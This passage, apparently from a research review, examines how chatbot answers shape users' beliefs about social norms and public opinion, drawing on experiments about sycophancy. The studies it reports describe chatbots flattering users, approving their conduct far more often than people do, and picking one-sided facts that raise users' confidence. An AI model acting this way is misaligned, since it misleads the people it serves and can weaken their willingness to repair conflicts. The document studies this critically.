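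National averages also hide minority views. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found considerable disagreement about norms among people judging situations in their own country, and argues against giving each country a single label. Simulating each group separately doesn't always solve this. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, when simulating Chinese survey respondents, failed to capture what people with low incomes or no college education thought about capitalism.

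Sometimes people misjudge what others believe, which is called pluralistic ignorance. "What most people think" can then mean either the view most people hold or the view they believe most people hold. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) draws on a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people guessed that only 43% were.

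Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict the guesses. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Haiku, came within about 5 percentage points of the average guess in a typical country when given data that included the country's true level of willingness. It came within about 8 points when given only the country's name. The models were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries.

A chatbot that presented the public's guess as fact would reinforce the mistake, while reporting the real figure could help correct it. Powdthavee and Geiger asked specifically for the guess, so their results don't show which answer an ordinary question would get.

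### Whether chatbots draw users towards the centre

If chatbots give everyone roughly the same answer, they could make people's political views more alike. John Burn-Murdoch made this argument in "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite" (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes. Using data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, he concluded that chatbots nudge people on both sides away from extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts.

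No real users took part. According to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, gave half of them beliefs taken from the survey data, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as

new opinion = 0.8 × original opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

For example, on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), a chatbot might answer −1 to both a user at −8 and a user at +8. If each user gives that answer a 20% weight, they end up at −6.6 and +6.2, and the gap between them shrinks from 16 points to 12.8. The gap shrinks by a fifth whatever the chatbot's position, as long as both users get the same answer, so the size of the effect comes largely from the assumed weight.

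Rosen-Birch objects that the weight rests on a study of chatbots that were instructed to persuade people, which most chatbots are not. His other objection, that Burn-Murdoch ignores sycophancy, goes a little too far because the formula allows for it. A chatbot that only repeated each user's opinion would not have changed anyone's views, so some of the chatbots' answers must have been more moderate than the users' opinions. A better reason for doubt is that a language model playing a partisan may not push for agreement as hard as a real partisan does.

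The analysis is reasonable evidence that chatbots often give moderate answers, but weak evidence about how far they would shift real people's opinions. It also concerns users' own opinions rather than their beliefs about what other people think. A conservative might move towards the centre after talking to a chatbot and still think that most people are on the right.

### Two opposite predictions

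Mirroring the user and repeating the prevailing view should have opposite effects on beliefs about other people. Suppose again that 70% of a country holds view A and 30% holds view B.

| What the chatbot does | What supporters of A hear | What supporters of B hear |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the user | A | B |
| Repeats the country's majority view | A | A |
| Repeats a view that is common online but not in the country | B | B |

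If users treat a chatbot's answers as a sign of what most people think, a chatbot that agrees with each user will make each side's view seem common to its own supporters. This strengthens the false consensus effect and moves the two sides' estimates of public opinion apart. A chatbot that repeats the prevailing view will make everyone's estimates converge. If that view is the country's own majority view, people will be right about which side is larger, though they may overestimate the margin. If it comes from elsewhere and differs from the country's majority view, both sides will be wrong about which is larger, and supporters of the majority view will believe that they are in the minority.

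Whether a chatbot mirrors the user or repeats the prevailing view depends mostly on how much it can tell about the user's views. Given a neutral question and no memory of the user, it has no opinion to mirror, so it should repeat the prevailing view. Most tests of political leaning work this way, so they are likely to miss mirroring. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* acknowledges that its own quizzes could not fully capture chatbots' behaviour over long conversations.

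Once users state an opinion, mirroring becomes much stronger, and a memory profile can have a similar effect without the user saying anything.

How firmly a model favours one side also affects how often it changes its answer. Liu and colleagues added a line to the prompt that attributed the other group's answer to some source. Models that training had left neutral between the two parties changed 13% to 21% of the relevant answers, while models that had favoured the same party throughout changed at most 2%. The line did not present the answer as the user's opinion, so this is only indirect evidence about mirroring. But it fits the earlier finding that models rarely give in on well-established facts and often do on questions without a clear answer.

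This evidence suggests that a chatbot will mostly repeat the prevailing view when someone asks whether it is rude to belch at a job interview, and mostly agree with the user when someone describes a fight with their sister and asks who was in the wrong. Both can happen in one conversation. Someone who asks neutrally whether most people would mind a guest leaving a party early may get a fair estimate at first. If they then explain that they were the guest and had been tired, the chatbot may tell them that nobody would mind.

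## Do people take a chatbot's answer as what most people think?

Suppose the guest who left the party early asks a chatbot about it and gets the reply "No, that wasn't rude." The reply judges the guest's behaviour without saying what other people think. If the guest concludes from it that most people wouldn't have minded, the guest has made the consensus inference. Had the chatbot replied "Most people wouldn't mind", the guest would only have had to believe it. Chatbots often mix the two kinds of statement, so a real conversation usually doesn't show whether the user inferred a norm or read one.

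### Four ways to hear an answer

The guest could take "that wasn't rude" as what most people think. Chatbots are trained on text that millions of people wrote, and a user who knows this may think the answer roughly sums up what those people believe. Or the guest could treat the chatbot as an expert on etiquette, much as a patient treats a doctor as an expert on medicine. Few patients assume that the public shares their doctor's opinion of antibiotics. An expert's answer is evidence of what is correct, but it is evidence of what other people think only if they tend to know what is correct.

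People could also take the answer as a neutral summary of what different people think. A one-sided answer would then suggest to them that few people disagree, because they would expect a neutral summary to mention disagreement. Or they could see the chatbot as one more speaker, whose opinion counts about as much as a friend's.

Experiments could tell these apart, because each makes a different prediction.

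| How users hear the answer | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The crowd's view | A chatbot's answer moves estimates of public opinion further than the same words from one person |
| An expert's view | Users' own opinions move more than their estimates of public opinion, especially where they think the public is ill-informed |
| A neutral summary | A one-sided answer moves estimates a long way, and an answer that gives both sides moves them towards an even split |
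| One more speaker's opinion | A chatbot and a single person move estimates equally far |

To run all of these tests, a researcher would have to ask participants what they think and what they believe others think, both before and after they read the chatbot's answer. Some participants would also have to get the same words from a human. No study so far has done all of this. Users may also interpret answers differently depending on the topic, taking an answer about tax law as expert advice but one about tipping as what most people think.

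### How far a belief should move

The readings justify very different changes in belief. Suppose the guest has only a vague idea of what share of people would approve of leaving early. A Beta(5,5) distribution, a bell-shaped curve over the possible shares from 0% to 100%, centred on 50%, can represent this. It is about as firm as a belief based on ten people's opinions, five for and five against.

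To update the belief, the guest multiplies the curve at each possible share *p* by the chance of getting this answer if *p* were the true share, and then rescales it. If the answer counts as the approval of *n* people picked at random, the new estimate is

(5 + *n*) / (10 + *n*)

With one person this gives 6/11, or 55%, and with twenty it gives 25/30, or 83%. If the chatbot would have said "that wasn't rude" whatever the public thought, its answer is not evidence of public opinion, so the estimate stays at 50%.

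| What the guest takes the answer to be | Chance of the answer if a share *p* approves | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic agreement | 1 | 50% |
| One person's approval | *p* | 55% |
| A correct report of the majority's view | 1 if *p* is above 50%, otherwise 0 | 62% |
| Twenty people's approval | *p*²⁰ | 83% |

An expert's answer has no fixed place in this table because its effect depends on how much the guest thinks others share the expert's standards.

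When a chatbot correctly reports the majority's view, a user's estimate of how many people agree changes much less than it would if twenty people each approved of that view, because the majority could be narrow. A user who treats the report as unanimous approval from a crowd will often overestimate how many people agree.

The figure of twenty is arbitrary. Nothing about a chatbot fixes how many people its answer represents, and writers who copy each other provide less information than the same number of independent writers. The answer should also count for much more when the question is directly about American manners than when it gives one side's account of a quarrel. Whatever the right number, people who treat the answer as the view of twenty people would move about seven times as far as people who treat it as the view of one (33 points against 4.5). An experiment of reasonable size should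 detect that difference.

### The die-rolling experiment

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether people take a chatbot's answer as what most people think. It used GPT-J, a small model from 2021 that is far weaker than today's chatbots. Participants read a single piece of advice and couldn't reply.

Leib and colleagues set out three competing predictions for how people act when they know whether advice comes from a human or an AI. They might follow a human's advice more, in part because many people distrust algorithms on ethical questions and because norms come from human behaviour, so a human may be a better guide to those norms. They might follow AI advice more, because a model trained on a huge amount of human writing could represent most people's beliefs better than one person does. Or they might follow both equally, for example because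 either gives them an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

To collect the advice, the researchers paid 367 people to write short texts encouraging either honesty or dishonesty in a game, then trained GPT-J further on those texts so that it could write its own. They screened the human and AI texts the same way and kept 20 of each kind from each source. A separate group of 1,817 people then played the game. Each rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that a tenth of players would receive £0.50 for every point they reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports should average about 3.5.

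Participants who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already lying. Among those who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their advice, the average was 4.59 after dishonest AI advice and 4.58 after dishonest human advice. Honest advice from either source made no detectable difference. Telling participants the source didn't change these results.

After the game, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how common, how appropriate and how justifiable it was to report a higher number than the one rolled. These are the averages for participants who knew the source of their advice:

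| Rating of over-reporting | After dishonest advice | After honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| How common (descriptive norm) | 76.0 | 66.7 |
| How appropriate (injunctive norm) | 33.9 | 26.0 |
| How justifiable | 41.0 | 28.5 |

The effect on these ratings did not differ significantly between AI and human advice. A short text from a language model can apparently shift what people believe about a norm, but Leib and colleagues found no sign that people treated it as the view of many people. Participants with AI advice read that the algorithm had trained on more than 500 million pages of English text, which made that interpretation easy. But they also read that it had trained on other participants' advice, which may have made its output seem like another participant's opinion.

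The experiment did not detect a difference between AI and human advice, but it could have missed a fairly large one. Dishonest advice raised the "how common" rating by 9.3 points more than honest advice did, and the confidence interval includes a gap of 6 or 7 points between the effects of the two sources, in either direction. AI advice could therefore have had about twice the effect of human advice. A sevenfold difference, like the one between twenty people and one person in the earlier example, is very unlikely.

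A bigger problem is that participants gave their ratings after reporting their rolls, so some who had lied may have called lying common to make themselves feel better. Dishonest advice would then have changed the ratings by leading participants to lie, rather than by giving them information about other people. The appropriateness ratings may also partly reflect participants' own views, so the ratings of how common lying is are better evidence of a change in beliefs about others.

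### Rules set by ChatGPT

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the die-rolling experiment with a current chatbot. The closest study is *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), an experiment on obedience led from the University of Bonn. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 coins, worth $0.10 each, which disappeared at a rate of one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus sign, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt no one.

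Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 64.3% of them followed it. The other half read that another user of the same survey site had chosen it, and 63.9% followed it. Suri and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction.

They also measured beliefs about norms more carefully than Leib and colleagues had. They paid participants for accurate guesses about how many others followed the rule, and the average guess was 68.3% for ChatGPT's rule and 66.8% for the human's. They measured beliefs about approval with Krupka and Weber's method, which pays people for matching others' ratings. None of these beliefs differed significantly between the two groups.

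This is good evidence that the name ChatGPT doesn't by itself make a rule seem more widely accepted. It is weaker evidence about whether people take a chatbot's answer as what most people think, because a chatbot's answer is usually an opinion rather than a rule to follow. A participant could think ChatGPT's rule was silly and still expect most people to obey it, without learning anything about what people think. Every group in the experiment also had a rule, so the results can't show how much either rule changed participants' beliefs.

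Participants who felt closer to the rule setter expected more people to follow the rule. On an 11-point scale of closeness, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 3.9 and other users of the site 5.7. Among those whose rule came from ChatGPT, the half who felt closer to it guessed that 73.5% of people would follow the rule, while the other half guessed 63.0%. The pattern was similar for the human rule setter. Suri and colleagues did not manipulate closeness, so people who feel close to others (or to chatbots) may expect more obedience in general. Still, someone who confides in a chatbot every day could infer more from its answers than a participant who only saw its name on a screen.

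### Doing what the experimenter seems to want

People sometimes follow a computer in an experiment because they think the experimenter wants them to. Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2021), in *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, tested this with 369 participants, who repeatedly chose whether to give up some of their own money to raise or lower a stranger's earnings. Halfway through, most participants spent 63 rounds learning to predict the choices of a computer, another participant or the majority of a group. Those choices were always more extreme than the participant's own in the same direction, whether generous or spiteful.

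Panizza and colleagues measured attitudes as an angle, where 0° means not caring about the stranger's money and 45° means valuing it as much as one's own. On average, participants' attitudes moved towards the choices they had seen by 4° for the computer, 6° for the single person and 5° for the group. Attitudes barely changed in a comparison group that saw no choices.

Some participants had often paid both to help and to hurt strangers, which makes little sense unless they thought the experimenter wanted to see them do both. Without these participants, the movement towards the computer's choices in the computer condition fell to 3° and no longer differed clearly from the change in the comparison group, while the effects of the person and the group remained. The computer condition contained only 13 such participants, but an analysis that measured how strongly each participant showed this tendency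 gave a similar result.

The program in this study was very different from a chatbot. Participants knew only that it followed a fixed criterion, so they had no reason to think it reflected human opinion. But experiments with chatbots could have the same problem. If a researcher shows participants an AI's advice and then asks what most people think, some may repeat the advice because it seems to be the expected answer.

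Panizza and colleagues also paid participants to guess which choices others would rate as appropriate. Their guesses were about the same whether they had watched a computer, a person or a group. Even watching real people apparently changed behaviour without changing beliefs about what is appropriate, so changes in behaviour are a poor measure of those beliefs.

### Guesses about others after a conversation

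The best test with recent chatbots is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for about three minutes, and others they made without a chat. Afterwards they could earn a small bonus by guessing what share of the other participants had chosen above a certain amount.

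The chatbots were sycophantic. With their standard instructions, 62% of the considerations they raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between the two sides' guesses about what other people think was 0.11 standard deviations smaller after a chat than without one. If participants had taken the considerations as a fair sample of opinion, the gap should have grown, because each side would have come away thinking its own view was more popular.

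Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that participants treated the chat as informative about other people's choices, which would fit the crowd reading or the neutral summary. But the chats also brought the two sides' own decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, so participants may have changed their guesses because they assumed others would decide as they did (the false consensus effect), or because they expected similar chats to sway others. To separate these explanations, one could check whether guesses about others changed among people whose own decisions did not.

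The results do suggest that users don't take everything a sycophantic chatbot tells them at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it, and learn from the remaining information. In the party example, a guest who expects automatic agreement would ignore "that wasn't rude" but might still take notice if the chatbot added that the host had probably hoped for a longer visit.

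Two other findings on participants' own decisions support this account. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual reduced the convergence from 0.22 to 0.03 standard deviations, as we would expect if people discount only the amount of flattery they are used to. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, perhaps because they had learned what to expect.

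One participant in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) discounted a chatbot in this way, calling it unreliable "because it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Only two people in the group that used this chatbot complained about it changing its stance, but it was meant to argue against their views. Users of an ordinary chatbot may never see it change sides, because it agrees with them from the start.

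### Whether users think chatbots are neutral

Users who think a chatbot is neutral have no reason to discount its agreement with them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) asserts that people experience chatbots' advice as neutral but offers no data of its own. It cites a study by Howe and colleagues in which participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists. They rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced but would still rather take their own problems to a human. These ratings don't show that participants took ChatGPT's answers as what most people think, because advice can be balanced without reflecting public opinion.

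People seem to value balance. In the study of opinionated chatbots, users gave a balanced chatbot an average trust score of 5.49, one that reinforced their view 5.17, and one that opposed it 4.56. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than each of the others. But the reinforcing chatbot scored well without being neutral, so trust is not a reliable sign that users think a chatbot is impartial.

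Americans apparently don't expect chatbots to agree with everything. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, rates claims as true when users ask it to check them. The median answer was between 45% and 54%. But the question was about other people's claims, and the same adults might expect more agreement when users ask about their own behaviour.

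Political preferences also seem to affect which chatbot people consult. According to Wack and Warren, a study by Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok to check claims on X were more often Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), citing earlier work by the same group, describes Perplexity as the more neutral of the two. If users thought every chatbot gave the same neutral summary, their politics shouldn't affect their choice. They might think only their preferred chatbot is neutral, or they might want one that favors their side. A Republican who thinks Grok leans right could take its answer as a sign of what other Republicans think, but not of what most Americans do.

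### Calling on a chatbot to settle an argument

On X, users can bring Grok into an argument by tagging it in a reply, and it answers publicly, usually within minutes. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests came in the middle of an existing thread. Users wanted information in 36.6% of cases and asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8%.

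Another 12.5% fell under "debate", which included questions such as "Who is right?" and requests for an opinion on the best footballer. People who used Grok more than once made such requests more often than one-time users (18.6% against 10.3%). Some users clearly do want the chatbot to settle disputes, but that means trusting it to know the rules or the facts rather than to report what most people think.

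The requests that Wack and Warren collected suggest the same thing. They sampled 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". Of the requests whose answers they could recover, 89.8% were about whether a claim was accurate, and most of the rest were about whether a quotation or image was genuine. Their search phrases would have missed most questions about norms, such as "is this normal?", so the sample doesn't show how rare such questions are. But someone who loses an argument because Grok sided with their opponent may well decide they had the facts wrong and still believe that most people agree with them.

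Participants in a more controlled study also deferred to AI on matters of fact. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) had participants start out disagreeing with an AI on exactly half of a set of opinion questions. After they read its answers, agreement rose from 50% to 65.2%. Final agreement was even higher on factual claims, although that doesn't prove the AI changed more minds there. This fits slightly better with people treating the AI as an expert than as a guide to what most people think, since expertise matters most where a question has a correct answer. But a shift in opinion alone can't show which they are doing, because people also follow a majority they think is right.

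Grok's answers often don't make clear whose view they are giving. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. A phrase like "reports confirm" could refer to one article or to nearly everyone who has looked into the matter, and a reader who assumes the second may overestimate the level of agreement.

Some people who send a chatbot a request don't want an answer. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the requests, and it marked 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person they are arguing with rather than to learn what others think. They want onlookers to see the chatbot agree with them, which helps only if the onlookers respect its answer.

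X also has a system, Community Notes, that measures agreement between people. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note only when contributors who have tended to rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. A displayed note is therefore evidence that people with different views agree on something. Grok's replies involve no vote, yet in Wack and Warren's sample Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that displayed a note.

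Most of those answers probably had few readers. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply received 44 views and no likes, so the person who asked was often the main reader. That person quickly gets a verdict on who is right, while a note that might show what other people agree on usually comes hours later or not at all.

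## What a chatbot's agreement does to users' judgement of themselves

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually wants to know who was in the wrong. If the chatbot takes their side, they may become more certain that they were right. They may also come to believe that most people would agree. Since 2025, researchers have measured the first effect several times but have hardly measured the second.

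### How often chatbots approve of what users did

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models' answers with people's. They used 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts whose writers the forum's users had blamed. They also used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

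When they took a clear position on the requests for advice, people approved of what the user had done or planned in 39% of answers, and the models in 87% on average. The models sided with the writer on 51% of the Reddit posts. The researchers had picked only posts that the forum condemned, so the human figure there is 0%. The models approved of 47% of the harmful acts, for which there were no human answers to compare.

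Most reports of the study quote a single figure, that the models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), this figure covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts together. It must mean percentage points, because it lies between the separate gaps of 48 and 51 points for the two sets, and a ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated it as a ratio, describing a model as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user. On the advice requests, the models affirmed users about 2.2 times as often as people did, which is over 120% more.

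The size of the gap between models and people also depends on which answers are counted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues left out answers that were neutral or only implied approval, because human annotators couldn't reliably tell the two apart. According to an earlier version of the paper, this removed 69% of the human answers to the advice requests and 57% to 86% of the models' answers, depending on the model. When those answers are included in the total, people explicitly approved in 12% of cases and the models in 25% on average, ranging from 11% for Mistral-7B to 40% for DeepSeek-V3. The models still approved about twice as often as people, but the gap was 13 percentage points instead of 48.

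These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones behave similarly. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026, with 60 standard opening messages in which the user stated which way they were leaning on a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no clear trend among models released since 2024.

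### Approval and blame for the same conduct

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined that they had caused one of four conflicts, all taken from Reddit posts where other users had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. In one, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. His sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Participants read a reply that either cleared or blamed them, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

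In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after approval than after blame.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
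|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

In the first experiment, ratings were roughly 3.3 on the scale after blame and 5.3 after approval, so participants tended to think they had been somewhat wrong if they read blame and somewhat right if they read approval. With a real conflict, the effect on feeling right was about half as large, perhaps because participants knew much more about the conflict than the chatbot did. In the messages participants wrote, 75% of those who had read or heard blame apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

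Changing the tone made no detectable difference. A reply that began "Hey there" and sounded like a close friend changed participants' ratings of themselves about as much as an impersonal one did. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply did not reduce the effect either. Those who believed a person had written it rated it as better and more trustworthy, but approval had a similar effect on both groups' sense of being right.

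In the die-rolling experiment, too, AI and human advice influenced people about equally. Neither result suggests that people treat an AI's opinion as the opinion of many people, though people's ratings of their own conduct test this only indirectly.

Approval had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. The researchers didn't manipulate how objective the adviser seemed, so participants may have rated it as objective because they liked its verdict.

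### What the approving replies left out

The replies to the imagined conflicts differed in what they conveyed about norms as well as in their verdict. To write the blaming versions, the researchers had GPT-4o follow the arguments of the Reddit comment that had condemned the writer of the post, so these replies conveyed the community's norm, sometimes explicitly. In the pregnancy example, participants who got the blaming version read that announcing a pregnancy at six weeks "is generally considered early", while those who got the approving version read that sharing such news is natural. The second group didn't know that Reddit users had judged the case, and nothing in the reply hinted at it.

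The two groups may therefore have differed in how right they felt partly because only one of them learned a norm. A participant who reads that most people wait longer to announce a pregnancy may feel guilty because of that fact rather than the chatbot's disapproval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues never asked how many people would blame the participant, so their data can't show whether this happened.

In the live conversations, the approving chatbot also mentioned how the other party might see things in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the blaming chatbot did so far more often. The other party's view isn't a norm, but people learn norms partly by hearing complaints, and a user who never hears a particular complaint may not realise that anybody would make it.

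### The missing middle

None of the three experiments shows what participants would have thought without a chatbot. The results only compare being backed with being blamed, so approval may have made participants feel more right than before, blame may have made them feel more wrong, or both. The blaming chatbot was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user described, so it does not represent an ordinary chatbot giving honest advice. The researchers had also asked for conflicts in which reasonable people could side with either party, so in some conversations the blaming chatbot was probably less fair than the approving one.

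The approving version was more realistic. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without the special instructions, both models approved of users about as often as the approving version did.

Neutral replies would have been hard to use as a comparison because the researchers found that participants often took them as approval. Someone who asks how to calm down an angry sister and gets practical suggestions may well conclude that the sister is the problem. A better comparison would have been a group that discussed something unrelated or had no discussion.

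### Trust in a chatbot that agrees

Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the approving chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Stanford adds that participants described both kinds of chatbot as objective equally often. In the earlier version of the paper, 7% of participants who had received approval and 8% of those who had received blame mentioned objectivity or fairness when they wrote down their impressions. This measure is weak because it misses participants who thought the chatbot was objective or fair but didn't write it down.

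Participants may have failed to notice flattery because the models seldom told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The reply Stanford quotes begins "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. "Unconventional" implies that most people don't do this, but the rest of the sentence presents his behaviour favourably. A user could understand the descriptive norm correctly and still think that people who heard the reasons would approve.

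People don't necessarily want as much agreement as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic than usual slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The two studies are consistent if people dislike being told they are wrong but gain nothing from extra praise once a chatbot already agrees with them.

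### Politics and the average person

A chatbot's agreement can also make people surer of their political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, whose methods Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and rated both again. One group discussed gun control with an ordinary version, another with a version instructed to affirm their views, and a third with a version instructed to challenge them. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs.

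The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the studies, the affirming chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, and the challenging ones did the opposite. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary versions had no effect on attitudes, and even the instructed ones changed them only in some cases. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the possible effects of unusually agreeable chatbots than of the effects of ordinary ones.

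Participants saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. If they judge replies about social norms the same way, they will discount those that say other people disagree with them and accept those that don't. Their impression of a chatbot's neutrality would then depend largely on whether it agrees with them, making that impression a poor guide to whether the chatbot summarizes public opinion fairly.

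After talking with an affirming chatbot, participants were also more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Such a rating involves a belief about other people's traits, but not about their opinions. It can rise because someone thinks more highly of themselves or less highly of everyone else, and only the second would change their idea of how people normally behave. A higher rating could even make people less likely to believe that others agree with them, because those who think they are unusually perceptive may expect most others to miss what they see.

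The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which an agreeable chatbot usually provides together. Some chatbots gave facts supporting or opposing the participant's view, while others validated or disagreed with the participant without giving facts. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

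Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in people's decisions. The share of arguments that supported a participant's leaning predicted the final decision better than how much the chatbot agreed, and flattery predicted it worst. These correlations don't prove that the arguments influenced the decisions, but they fit Rathje and colleagues' experiment and Cheng, Lee and colleagues' study, in which a friendlier tone changed nothing. A chatbot that doesn't flatter its users could therefore still mislead them through the facts it selects.

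### Why selected facts raise confidence

Facts can mislead someone who reasons perfectly if they were chosen to fit what that person already believed. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove this for a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user sees initial evidence, gives each hypothesis *h* a probability p(*h*), and picks one, *h**, with probability p(*h**). The user then tells the chatbot about *h** and receives new evidence *d*.

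An unbiased chatbot picks *d* from the world as it is. After enough replies, the user will favour whichever hypothesis best matches the world, whatever they told the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot picks *d* as though *h** were true, with probability p(*d* | *h**), and the user mistakes this for evidence drawn from the world. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might pick and the replies they might get, the user's new belief in *h* is

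Σ_d [p(*d* | *h*) p(*h*) / Σ_h′ p(*d* | *h*′) p(*h*′)] × Σ_h* p(*d* | *h**) p(*h**) = p(*h*)

The bracket is Bayes' rule, and the factor after it is the probability of receiving *d*. That factor cancels the bracket's denominator, leaving p(*d* | *h*) p(*h*), which sums to p(*h*) over all possible replies. So on average, the user's belief doesn't move towards the truth. But each user keeps receiving evidence that fits their own guess and becomes surer of it.

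The same argument applies to a hypothesis about a norm. Suppose 1,000 people wonder whether most hosts mind when a guest leaves early, and each thinks it 60% likely that most don't. In line with the model, 600 of them tell the chatbot that most hosts don't mind, and 400 tell it that most do. Suppose also that the host doesn't mind in 70% of true stories about guests leaving early if most hosts don't mind, and in 30% if most do. The chatbot tells each person ten true stories in the proportions that fit their guess. The host doesn't mind in seven of the stories told to the 600, and in three of those told to the 400.

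People in the first group typically hear seven stories of unbothered hosts and three of annoyed ones. If they think the chatbot picked the stories at random, they become about 98% sure that most hosts don't mind. The others hear the reverse and become about 95% sure that most hosts do mind. Average confidence that most hosts don't mind is still about 60% across all 1,000 people, and it would be the same whatever hosts think. A survey that measured only the average would find no effect, although nearly everyone had become confident and many were wrong.

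The chatbot in this example changes users' beliefs about other people directly, through the stories it chooses. It never gives its own opinion, so users don't need to infer a consensus from one. As with automatic agreement, this only works on users who don't know what the chatbot is doing.

### A guessing game with number sequences

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a game with GPT-5.1. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence. Many people's first guess in games like this is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and a sequence like 8-10-12 seems to confirm it.

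| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had almost the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. With both, participants became more confident and few found the rule. A fifth version was instructed to praise participants but was given no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its participants found the rule. This also suggests that praise does less damage than selected evidence.

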